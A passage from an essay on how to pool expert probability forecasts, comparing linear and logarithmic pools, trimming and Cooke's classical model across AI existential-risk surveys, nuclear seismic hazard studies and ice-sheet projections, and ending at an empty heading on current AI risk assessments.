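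Metaculus provides another example of how much weights can matter. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares two official summaries of one series of questions about global catastrophes. The community prediction implied a 12.16% chance that the human population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. The site's own combined forecast, which also used forecasters' track records, implied 3.66%. A separate question on outright extinction by 2100 stood at 0.3%. The essay also quotes a forecaster who complained that these questions offer no incentive to do well, and that some people have joked about betting low because they won't get a score if everyone is dead. An outlying low forecast made for that reason carries no information about the risk, and neither method of combining forecasts can distinguish it from a sincere one.

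The wording of a question can change estimates much more than the weights or the pooling rule. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, in the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An institute staff member replied that the format probably affected tournament participants less, because specialists had already thought about the topics and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even if the effect on them were a thousand times smaller, it would still be a factor of 1,000, compared with 22 for the pooling rule.

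Finally, the result depends on who is on the panel. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided that no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Samotsvety's figure came from 13 people, and pooling their forecasts by another rule would not have produced the tournament's estimate.

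### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022, the main dispute over an essay about AI was which of the two pools to use. Bates estimated in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation. The foundation's own central estimate was 15%, and it had said 3% would be low enough to change its plans.

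Bates used a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires several steps to happen in sequence. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Their average answers were as follows.

| Step, once someone has invented the AI | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 72.8% |
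| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%.

Bates argued that multiplying averages hides how uncertain people are about each step. The essay therefore simulated 5,000 possible worlds, each time drawing one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplying the six answers together. One low answer keeps the product low, because no other answer can exceed 100%. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% bring the product down to 1.3% before the sixth is included. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulated worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of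 them.

The headline estimate of 1.6% is the logarithmic pool of these 5,000 results, and their linear pool is about 9.65%. The headline estimate also depends on Bates having clipped answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, which kept the zero veto from applying.

Critics replied that only one of the simulated worlds is real, so their risks should be averaged as ordinary probabilities. One critic, who worked at the foundation behind the contest but had no part in the judging, gave an example with two coins. The first coin is fair. The second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, and nobody knows which. A player wins if both land heads, so her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. If the two cases are equally likely, her overall chance is 25%, and she should accept a bet that pays $80 if she wins and costs her $20 if she loses. The logarithmic pool of 1% and 49% is 9%,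 which would lead her to turn down a bet worth $5 on average.

Bates answered that the simulations came from a survey, so summarising them was closer to pooling forecasts than to averaging over coins. Bates also conceded that there might be no principled reason to prefer either average, and said that the essay was mainly about the whole distribution. Neither 1.6% nor 9.65% shows that the risk is probably low but possibly very high, and someone who knows this may want to find out which it is.

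The reply doesn't justify the headline figure. If the simulated results are possible worlds, as the essay calls them, the critics are right and the probability is 9.65%. If they are forecasts, it is unclear whose, since each combines answers from up to six people. A defender of the logarithmic pool made this point in the discussion, arguing that the essay's main error was treating the steps as independent and that it should have pooled each respondent's total estimate.

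Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and one forecaster gives each step a 90% probability while another gives each step 10%.

| Procedure | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 25% | 25% |
| Mix the forecasters' answers in every combination, multiply, then pool | 25% | 12.5% |
| Multiply each forecaster's own answers, then pool | 41% | 17% |

Mixing the answers lowers both pooled estimates relative to the last row, because it separates the pessimist's two high answers. People who worry about one step often worry about the others, so random mixing probably understated the risk Bates's respondents had in mind.

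The first two rows may also explain an oddity in the essay. With independent draws, the arithmetic mean of the products should almost equal the product of the arithmetic means. But the mean of the products was 9.65%, while the product of the essay's step averages was 18.7%. Most likely, those step averages are averages of odds, which exceed ordinary averages when most answers are well above 50%. If so, logarithmic pooling produced both the 18.7% and the 1.6%, and they differ because the first was pooled before multiplying and the second after.

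### Surveys of researchers and expert panels

Answers to surveys of AI researchers also have a long upper tail. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a journalist can report either "one in twenty" or "one in six" from the same answers.

Small changes in wording also affect these answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that its survey asks similar questions in several ways because earlier respondents had reacted to seemingly unimportant differences in framing. In 2023, researchers gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment through a loss of control over AI than to the same outcomes from AI advances in general, although the first seems to be a special case of the second. No pooling rule can correct this kind of inconsistency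 in the answers.

The mean and median are closer in more worried groups. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and other existential risk work, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so the panel had several high outliers but nobody near zero. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the 2023 question from the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. Both groups had chosen to attend an event about the danger, so their answers are not comparable with the researchers'.

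The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the latest results from a standing panel, but only as medians. It surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one where it progresses rapidly.

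| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The assumption about progress changes the forecast for 2100 fivefold and the one for 2030 more than twelvefold. Slow and rapid progress are alternatives in the same sense as the critics' coins. If an expert accepts both medians for 2100 and thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely and the only possibilities, she should put the overall risk at 6%, the linear pool of the two medians. Using their logarithmic pool, 4.5%, would be a mistake. How to pool her 6% with another expert's figure is a separate question, and we can't tell from the published medians how far apart the experts were.

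### How much spread makes the rule matter?

The ratio of mean to median tends to rise as the median falls.

| Panel and question | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience, AI | about 50% | 50.5% | 1.0 |
| Summit attendees, extinction or disempowerment | 25% | 34% | 1.4 |
| AI researchers in 2023, AI | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |
| Tournament, AI extinction, per year | 0.0129% | 0.120% | 9.3 |
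| Tournament, natural extinction, per year | 0.000064% | 0.0084% | 131 |

This is partly arithmetic. If the median is m, half of the panel's estimates are at or below m and no estimate can exceed 100%, so the mean cannot be higher than (1 + m)/2. The mean can therefore be at most 1.5 times a median of 50%, just over 10 times a median of 5%, and about 500 times a median of 0.1%.

The spread of the forecasts determines how much of that room the mean uses. Suppose the log-odds follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and nearly all of the probabilities are small. Then

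linear pool ≈ logarithmic pool × e^(σ²/2)

About two-thirds of the forecasts then lie within a factor of e^σ of the middle one, in either direction.

| Two-thirds of the forecasts lie within a factor of | Linear pool divided by logarithmic pool |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 14 |

Rodriguez's estimates belong in the first row. People who work from similar evidence commonly disagree by a factor of two or three, and at that level the choice of pooling rule matters less than most other choices in the analysis. When forecasters typically differ from the middle of the group by a factor of ten, the choice of rule can matter more than anything they learned from one another.

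The formula fails for the tournament's AI forecasts. Their 95th percentile is 489,000 times their 5th. If their logarithms followed a bell curve, the linear pool would be nearly 2,800 times the logarithmic pool, but it is only 22 times as large. The forecasts spread much further below the median than above it. In annual terms, the median is more than 10,000 times the 5th percentile, while the 95th percentile is only 46 times the median. The high forecasts raise the linear pool to nine times the median, and the very low ones pull the logarithmic pool down to less than half of it. Most of the difference between the two pools on AI extinction therefore comes from the participants who gave the highest probabilities.

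## What have nuclear and climate assessors done about a lone extreme expert?

Nuclear regulators met this problem in the 1980s, when two large studies pooled expert opinion on earthquakes at US nuclear plants and produced very different mean hazard estimates. The US Geological Survey had warned that a major earthquake, like the one at Charleston in 1886, could strike elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at 69 sites. The power industry funded its own study of 56 sites by the Electric Power Research Institute.

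Both studies estimated seismic hazard, the annual probability that shaking at a site exceeds a given strength. Livermore asked eleven experts where and how often earthquakes occur and five how strongly the ground shakes at a distance, then calculated the hazard for every pairing of experts from the two groups. The institute had six teams assess where and how often earthquakes occur, and its own analysts weighted the models of ground shaking.

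The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher. The medians differed much less, according to Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*.

### Did one ground-motion expert cause the gap?

People sometimes blame the gap on a single ground-motion expert at Livermore, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. If four of five equally weighted experts imply an annual hazard of one in 100,000 and the fifth implies one in 1,000, the mean is about 21 times the four experts' figure, while the median is still one in 100,000.

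The official accounts suggest a broader cause than one extreme expert. The National Research Council, which reviewed the dispute for the regulator, compared the two studies at three sites. At two of them, Livermore's median was also well above the institute's, and one extreme expert in five could not easily have caused that. A first investigation in 1987 attributed the disagreement to different ground-motion models, different minimum earthquake sizes, and a correction for local soil that only Livermore had made. Later work at Livermore traced it to how its staff had questioned the experts.

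The trouble lay partly in a standard formula for the number of earthquakes, N, of magnitude m or more:

log₁₀ N = a − bm

Livermore had sent out questionnaires asking for a, b and the uncertainty in each. Suppose an expert's best guesses are a = 3 and b = 1, which give a magnitude 7 earthquake once in 10,000 years. If she allows that b might be 0.8 and keeps a at 3, the formula gives one every 400 years. It also gives six times as many magnitude 4 earthquakes, which the local record may contradict. An expert who fills in a and b separately may not notice the conflict.

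In 1992 and 1993 Livermore interviewed its experts again, showed them the historical record, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Sobel reports in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* that their preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank at every magnitude. For shaking of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity, the mean hazard fell by a factor of 5 to 30.

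Revising the earthquake frequencies alone cut the mean about fivefold, so ground motion was only part of the problem. Revising the ground-motion answers cut the mean by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. These comparisons change a whole panel's answers at once, so they don't show what the mean or median would have been without any one member.

The revision also shows how a mean can fall sharply while best guesses stay the same. By the bell-curve formula applied earlier to extinction forecasts, narrowing the standard deviation of the logarithms from 3 to 2 cuts the mean twelvefold and leaves the median unchanged. Much of Livermore's upper tail had come from combinations of a and b that the experts rejected once they saw the implications.

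Even after the revision, the mean and median were far apart for the strongest shaking. Sobel's figures for the Arkansas plant are typical.

| Peak acceleration | Mean annual probability | Median annual probability | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05g | 1 in 790 | 1 in 1,900 | 2.4 |
| 0.15g | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 3.6 |
| 0.5g | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 440,000 | 6.1 |
| 1g | 1 in 580,000 | 1 in 6 million | 10 |

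### An integrator instead of a vote

The regulator, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute had meanwhile set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, chaired by Robert Budnitz, to find a better procedure. In its 1997 guidance, the committee concluded that past studies had gone wrong more through procedure than through science. In the most elaborate of its four levels of study, a "technical facilitator/integrator", usually a team of two or three people, runs the panel's discussions and takes responsibility for the final distribution.

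The integrator asks each expert to give their own assessment of the competing models and to estimate how opinion is spread across the whole informed scientific community. The result should represent that community, and the panel is only a sample of it. Experts who can't agree on a model may still agree on how opinion is spread. At the committee's workshops, participants disagreed about which single ground-motion model to use, but gave remarkably similar weights to the range of models.

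Assessors still usually weight experts equally, provided the experts are equally credible, have all seen the same data and form a fair sample of their field. Budnitz and colleagues warn that if those conditions fail, one indefensibly high probability can "swamp out the impact of all the other experts", as happened in some earlier studies.

They define an outlier as an expert who is far from the rest of the panel and also can't support her view with data or reasoning that the integrator and the other members accept. Their example is an expert in an earlier study who gave a probability of 1 to earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, throughout the northwestern United States. An unclipped logarithmic pool that included this forecast would also have given a probability of 1.

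On a panel of five, this expert has a fifth of the weight. But if he admits he may be the only one of a hundred specialists who thinks so, the guidance would give him a weight of 1/100. On the example panel, reducing the weight of the tenth member, who says 90%, from 1/10 to 1/100 lowers the linear pool from 11.3% to 3.4%.

Budnitz and colleagues advise against spending time on an expert whose hazard estimate is below average, because down-weighting that expert would barely change the mean. This advice is sound for a linear pool, but under a logarithmic pool a very low estimate would need at least as much scrutiny as a high one.

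Unlike a pooling rule, an integrator can use the experts' reasons as well as their numbers, and so can draw a curve that no fixed pair of weights would produce. Suppose two experts give different distributions because one accepts a piece of evidence that the other thinks irrelevant. The integrator may conclude that the evidence is irrelevant at very low values but can't be dismissed at moderate ones, and draw a curve that follows the second expert at very low values and moves towards the first at moderate ones.

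One objection is that counting supporters doesn't establish who is right. A lone expert with a new and correct theory gets the same 1/100 weight as a crank unless she can persuade the others. The definition of an outlier gives her some protection, because an expert with good evidence doesn't count as one, but the people who judge her evidence are the ones she disagrees with.

The National Research Council questioned instead whether experts can assess what their whole community thinks on every relevant issue. It liked the integrator, though, and found the committee's mathematical aggregation models incomplete and hard to follow. It suggested that, given the state of formal methods at the time, combining opinions by judgement may be at least as valid as using a formula. Neither body tested this by comparing integrators' results with those of formulas on questions with known answers.

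*Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reviewed a decade of the guidelines' use. It also found that they contain no measure of whether a study has captured the "center, body, and range" of informed opinion, as it is meant to.

The process can raise estimates as well as lower them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a trial at two plants, the hazard at Watts Bar came out higher than in Livermore's revised study, while the mean at Vogtle fell slightly. The commission's 2012 *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* keep the 1997 framework and describe how to run it. The commission recommends the process for new seismic hazard models, and it published broader advice in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024).

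### Mean or median hazard?

Even with a better procedure, a regulator still has to decide which point on the distribution of hazard estimates to use. The median was attractive because the two studies' medians had differed much less than their means, so a standard based on the median would have depended less on which study the regulator chose. Livermore's Jean Savy also recommended median estimates for designing a fusion laboratory at Princeton.

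The Nuclear Regulatory Commission at first used the median. It looked at 29 existing plants, worked out how often shaking would exceed the level each plant was designed to withstand, and set a median of one in 100,000 a year as the reference for new plants. One outlier cannot move a median much, but a change in models across the field can. Preliminary work by the Geological Survey in 2004 put the figure for the same 29 plants at about six or seven in 100,000, mainly because ground-motion models had changed.

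To estimate the risk of an accident, analysts combine the hazard with the chance that the plant fails at each level of shaking. The case for using the mean is that expected accidents add up across plants, while medians don't. Suppose two models put the frequency of serious damage at one in a million and one in 10,000 a year for every plant in a fleet of 100. If the models really are equally credible, the expected number of accidents over 40 years is 0.2, which is what the mean gives. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale gives 0.04, a fifth as many.

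When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later reassessed 96 operating plants, it used mean hazard curves. The mean is the right input for calculating expected harm, but it is sensitive to high outliers, which is why the median had been attractive. Much of the 1997 guidance therefore covers what to do before averaging.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked for many years at Delft University of Technology, addressed the same difficulty with his classical model. It weights each expert by how well she answers test questions from her own field, called seed questions, rather than by the judgment of an integrator or her colleagues. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the expert does not.

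For each question, the expert gives a value she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low. These three points divide the possible answers into four bands, to which she has in effect assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Write these as p₁ to p₄, and let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true answers that fell in each band over N questions. The mismatch between them is

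I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were exactly right would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. With a reasonable number of questions, assessors can calculate it by comparing 2NI with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, for informativeness, is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off. A linear pool then combines the experts' distributions using these weights.

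Take two experts who each answer 20 seed questions.

| True answers falling | Below the 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Careful expert | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Overconfident expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Half of the true answers fall outside the overconfident expert's 90% ranges. Her 2NI is 20.4, which gives a calibration score of 0.00014, while the careful expert's is 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83. Even if her narrow ranges earn her an informativeness score of 2, against 1 for the careful expert, she gets only 0.03% of the weight. If she then gives a disaster a 60% chance and the careful expert gives it 5%, the pooled probability is 32.5% with equal weights and 5.0% with the classical model.

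The penalty depends on having enough questions. With eight questions instead of 20, and two true answers falling in each band, an equally overconfident expert would score 0.04. She would keep about 9% of the weight if her colleague still scored 0.83.

The model is good at removing bad experts but much less good at ranking the rest, because luck also has a large effect on the weights. The calibration score is a p-value, so a perfectly calibrated expert's score is roughly equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, however many questions she answers. If two such experts are equally informative and their errors are independent, chance alone will give one of them more than twice the other's weight half the time, and more than ten times the other's weight one time in ten.

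### Ice sheets and the upper tail

Climate researchers turned to the classical model because computer models of ice sheets left out processes that might cause rapid collapse. In 2013 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and the risk analyst Willy Aspinall used it to combine specialists' estimates of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100. The median was 29 centimetres and the 95th percentile was 84. A larger exercise by Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and others in 2019 drew on 22 experts and gave a median of 51 centimetres and a 95th percentile of 178 for a world 5°C warmer.

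Planners of sea defences care most about the 95th percentile, where one expert can also have the most influence. Suppose one specialist thinks there is an even chance that the ice will add more than a metre to sea level, and all the others put the chance at 1%. If her weight is above about 8%, the pooled chance exceeds 5%, so the published 95th percentile is more than a metre rather than less. The pooled median would hardly change either way.

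Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal raised this kind of objection to the 2013 study, arguing that its headline figure concealed strong disagreement among the experts. When they reanalysed the same answers with a method less sensitive to outliers, the 95th percentile fell from 84 centimetres to 53. They also showed that some of the original result depended on the shape of the distributions the analysts had fitted to the experts' answers, which no expert had supplied. Their method changes several things at once, so the fall of 31 centimetres does not measure one expert's influence. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke defended their approach in a published reply.

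### Does weighting by performance work on new questions?

If an analyst chooses weights to fit the seed questions and then scores the pool on the same questions, the score will overstate the pool's performance. The decision theorist Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. When he tested the fitted weights on questions that hadn't been used to set them, he found no convincing advantage over equal weights.

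Abigail Colson and Cooke later ran a larger test on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them when graded on the same questions used to set the weights. They then set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and graded the pools on the rest. Performance weighting still won in 26 of the 33, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

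On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted pools were about 75% as well calibrated as the equally weighted ones but twice as informative, so they had the higher combined score, which is the product of the two. For many decisions, a much narrower range is worth a small loss of calibration. That trade is harder to justify for a tail risk, because narrowing a distribution removes probability from the tail first, and the decision depends on the tail.

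### What carries over to AI risk

Livermore's second round of interviews is the easiest part to copy. Before pooling an extreme forecast of AI catastrophe, staff can show the forecaster what it implies and ask whether she accepts it. For example, someone who puts the annual risk at 2.3% may balk at a 90% risk per century. But the seismologists could also check forecasts against small earthquakes, which are common, using a well-tested formula that connects their frequency to that of large ones. Nobody has a comparable formula that connects minor AI failures to human extinction.

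The 1/100 rule works only if it is clear who belongs to the expert community. Seismologists can roughly identify the informed specialists on eastern US earthquakes. On AI, a forecast of 25% by 2100 was the median at the 2026 summit on existential security and 66 times the median of the tournament's superforecasters, although the two groups answered somewhat different questions. Whether someone who says 25% is an outlier depends largely on which group the integrator treats as the community.

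Cooke's method requires seed questions, and there are plenty about AI, such as how AI systems will score on next year's tests, how much training a model will cost, and how many security incidents a company will report. These questions resolve quickly, and forecasters can't look up the answers in advance. They would reveal whether a specialist's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time.

Such questions are much further from the target than the ones the glaciologists used. An ice sheet that loses mass this decade is the same ice sheet that may collapse later, and the same physics governs both. But a forecaster can predict test scores very well and still know little about whether a far more capable system would escape human control. Short-run accuracy in the tournament did not track beliefs about long-run risk, so the results gave no sign that the two kinds of knowledge go together.

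The seed questions also test the wrong part of the probability scale. They check whether events to which an expert gives 5% happen about 5% of the time, and 20 questions are enough to catch gross errors, but they can't show whether her "one in a million" should have been one in a thousand. A dogmatist at either extreme could give sensible ranges for every seed question, earn a high calibration score, and carry full weight on the question about extinction. Among the experts who pass, chance would then play a large part in deciding whose view of extinction counts most.

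## Which rule should policymakers use for AI risk decisions?

A government deciding whether to pay for an AI safeguard needs to know whether the risk is above the safeguard's break-even point, the probability at which the expected saving equals the cost. Accuracy scores address that question only indirectly. Tammet and colleagues explain that a proper score adds up the losses from every possible yes-or-no decision, with break-even points from 0 to 1. The Brier score weights all of these points equally, so those below 2% get only 2% of the weight. The logarithmic score gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to about 9%. A pooling rule can have the best score overall and still put the risk on the wrong side of the one break-even point the government faces.

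### When averaging losses means averaging probabilities

Suppose a catastrophe would cost L, and the forecasters reason from rival theories, one of which is right. If wᵢ is the chance that forecaster i has the right theory, the expected loss is

w₁p₁L + … + wₙpₙL = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) · L

The expression in brackets is the linear pool. Averaging the theories' predicted losses gives the same result as pooling their probabilities linearly and multiplying by the loss. This equivalence is the main argument for using the linear pool in policy, but it depends on the weights being right and on every theory predicting a loss of the same size.

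If the theories disagree about the size of the loss, the staff should average expected losses instead of pooling the probabilities. Suppose one expert sees a 10% chance of an accident costing $10 billion, and another sees a 0.1% chance of one costing $10 trillion. Their expected losses are $1 billion and $10 billion, which average $5.5 billion. Pooling the probabilities and the costs separately and then multiplying gives about $250 billion, because this pairs the first expert's high probability with the second expert's enormous cost.

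Toby Ord's gamble applies the same identity to a gain. With a prize of 500, the gamble was better than a certain 10 under the linear pool but not under the logarithmic pool. Ord then makes the prize 1,000 times larger. If the first expert still says 10% and the second says one in a billion, the gamble's expected value is about 25,000 under the linear pool but only about 5.3 under the logarithmic pool. Ord finds it absurd that the logarithmic pool still favours the certain 10, since the first expert may well be right.

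Ord's example of an institution's lifespan shows that the same forecasts can produce very different summary figures. Two experts put the institution's annual risk of failure at 10% and 0.1%. The average of their expected lifespans is 505 years, which is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 0.198%. But if the experts are equally likely to be right, the correct risk for the first year is the linear pool, 5.05%. The two figures are compatible because each year of survival makes the pessimist less credible. After fifty years without a failure, the pooled risk for the following year is about 0.15%.

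In another of Ord's cases, one surveyor says that a holiday flat has a 50% chance of collapsing each night, and a second says one in 10 trillion. The logarithmic pool is about one in 3 million, which sounds safe, but the average of the two probabilities is 25%, and nobody should sleep there at that risk. Averaging the expected number of nights before collapse still gives about 5 trillion.

### The lottery ticket

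The lottery example, with nine forecasts of one in a hundred million and one of 10%, shows how equal weights can go wrong. Suppose the ticket costs $2 and the prize is $50 million. The ticket is worth $500,000 under the linear pool of 1% and about $2.50 under the logarithmic pool, so someone using either rule would buy it. The median and the trimmed mean give the correct value of 50 cents.

A defender of the linear pool can reply that the weights are wrong. The tenth person does not have a one-in-ten chance of being right, because anyone can count the possible combinations of numbers. The linear pool would reject the ticket only if her weight were below about three in ten million, which is reasonable for a lottery. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* who defended Mennen's position conceded that one should not simply average when one has this kind of background knowledge.

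A forecast of AI catastrophe can't be checked by counting combinations, as a lottery player's can, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss a forecaster as confidently as we dismiss the player. But a ten-member panel that weights everyone equally has not shown that she deserves a tenth of the weight. Ord's gamble and the lottery have the same structure, and readers draw opposite conclusions from them only because they assume that Ord's first expert is credible and the lottery player is not.

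### A safeguard that breaks even at 2%

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. It is worth buying if the risk exceeds 2%. The table shows whether the example panel's pooled estimate justifies buying it under each rule, and what the tenth member would have to forecast for the estimate to exceed 2%.

| Rule | The nine alone | Tenth says 90% | Tenth says one in a million | Tenth forecast needed to buy |
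|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Buy (2.54%) | Buy (11.3%) | Buy (2.29%) | Any, even 0 |
| Winsorized mean | Buy (2.01%) | Buy (3.31%) | Don't buy (1.80%) | Above 1.9% |
| Trimmed mean | Don't buy (1.83%) | Buy (2.85%) | Don't buy (1.61%) | Above 3.2% |
| Logarithmic pool | Don't buy (1.20%) | Buy (2.30%) | Don't buy (0.47%) | Above 69% |
| Trimmed mean in log-odds | Don't buy (1.25%) | Don't buy (1.63%) | Don't buy (0.91%) | None is enough |
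| Median | Don't buy (1.00%) | Don't buy (1.50%) | Don't buy (1.00%) | None is enough |

At this price, the tenth member cannot change the recommendation of the linear pool or the median. The members at 5% and 10% keep the linear pool above 2% whatever she reports. Under the winsorized mean, the trimmed mean and the logarithmic pool, the decision depends on which kind of outlier she is.

The linear pool's recommendation also depends on the tenth member if the safeguard only halves the risk, which doubles the break-even point to 4%. Without her, no rule would recommend buying the safeguard. With her forecast at 90%, only the linear pool recommends buying it, and any forecast from her above about 17% would be enough to produce that recommendation.

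Buying when the risk is below 2% wastes at most the $2 billion price. Failing to buy when the risk is higher can cost far more, depending on the panel. With the tenth member at 90%, if the official follows the median and the linear pool is right, her mistake has an expected cost of $9.3 billion. If she follows the linear pool and the median is right, the expected cost is only $0.5 billion. Assuming one of the two figures is correct, she should buy if the linear pool has more than about a 5% chance of being right.

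With the tenth member at one in a million, the comparison with the first panel reverses, and erring on the side of caution becomes the more expensive mistake. Following the linear pool when the logarithmic pool is right wastes $1.5 billion, while following the logarithmic pool when the linear pool is right costs $0.29 billion. She should buy only if the linear pool has more than about an 84% chance of being correct.

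### Competing defaults

Ord often favours the linear pool for decisions, and Mennen recommends it as a quick rule for general use. Suppose one expert says 1% or 3%, and another says one in ten thousand or one in a billion. Mennen argues that if the event is important enough for such differences to matter, the second expert's exact number matters much less than whether the first expert has considered the reasons for a very low figure and still has good grounds for a higher one.

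A drawback of this approach is that most of a panel can have almost no effect on the linear pool. Suppose seven forecasts fall tenfold each time, from 10% to one in ten million. Their linear pool is 1.59%, 159 times their median, and it stays at 1.59% if the lowest four forecasters all switch to 0. A defender would reply that expected losses work this way, because someone who dismisses the danger can remove only her own share of the expected loss, however sure she is.

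Jaime Sevilla prefers the logarithmic pool as a default, but he would average probabilities when the forecasts come from rival models. If the panel includes badly calibrated outliers, he would exclude them, or use the median if he could not. He also warns against trying several methods and choosing the result one likes best.

Sevilla applied the first exception to an analyst's estimate of the annual risk that a war ends humanity. The analyst had fitted many statistical distributions to past war deaths. Across the 100 that fitted best, the median risk was about six in 100 trillion and the mean was 0.13%. Sevilla thought the mean was more appropriate because the distributions were competing models, but the analyst kept the median. Sevilla also said that the priority was to rule out the more dangerous distributions.

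AI risk may fall under the same exceptions so often that the default rule rarely applies. The default is more useful for a panel of what Sevilla calls foxes, whose forecasts may differ mostly because of errors of judgement.

Trimming can protect a logarithmic pool from a careless near-zero forecast. Seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in a particular month. Their answers ranged from one in 100 million to 1%. The group dropped the lowest and highest and took the geometric mean of the rest, which gives about 0.066%. Without trimming, the logarithmic pool is 0.020% and the linear pool 0.20%. Trimming discarded the 1% forecast even though the member who gave it may have been the best informed. But if the group announces in advance that it will drop one forecast from each end, nobody can choose the rule to exclude a particular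 person, and readers can still examine the reasons behind the dropped forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. When a decision depends on whether the risk exceeds a threshold, the median of an odd-sized panel works as a majority vote. On a panel of 101, the median could be 0.1% even if fifty members put the risk at 90%. The median is attractive for a public body because a small faction cannot control the result, and members gain little or nothing by exaggerating. Publishing the 90th percentile as well would at least show that a large minority was alarmed.

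Other analysts would publish a range instead of a single number, but a range of 0.5% to 11% doesn't settle whether the official should buy the safeguard, because it contains the 2% break-even point. If she always acts on the upper end, she is using the highest forecast as her rule without saying so. Sevilla argues that the spread shows how much the estimate might move with new information. It helps the official decide whether to investigate further, but if she can't learn more in time, she needs a single best estimate.

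The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have neither a record of comparable events nor an established theory from which to derive them. No pooling rule can supply either. The wider literature on existential risk partly supports their view. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and found that researchers still often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist. One family of arguments, based on humanity's position in history, has produced estimates of both a 20% risk of extinction within a century and a risk below 2.5% over 5,100 years.

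Beard and colleagues nevertheless want more careful estimates, through structured interviews with experts, because governments have to set priorities among risks. An official who rejects all the estimates still has to decide whether to adopt the safeguard. If she turns it down purely because of its cost, she is acting as though the risk were below 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against expensive measures that only a particular probability can justify. It is weaker against measures such as better computer security, which are worthwhile for other reasons.

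### What AI risk assessments do now

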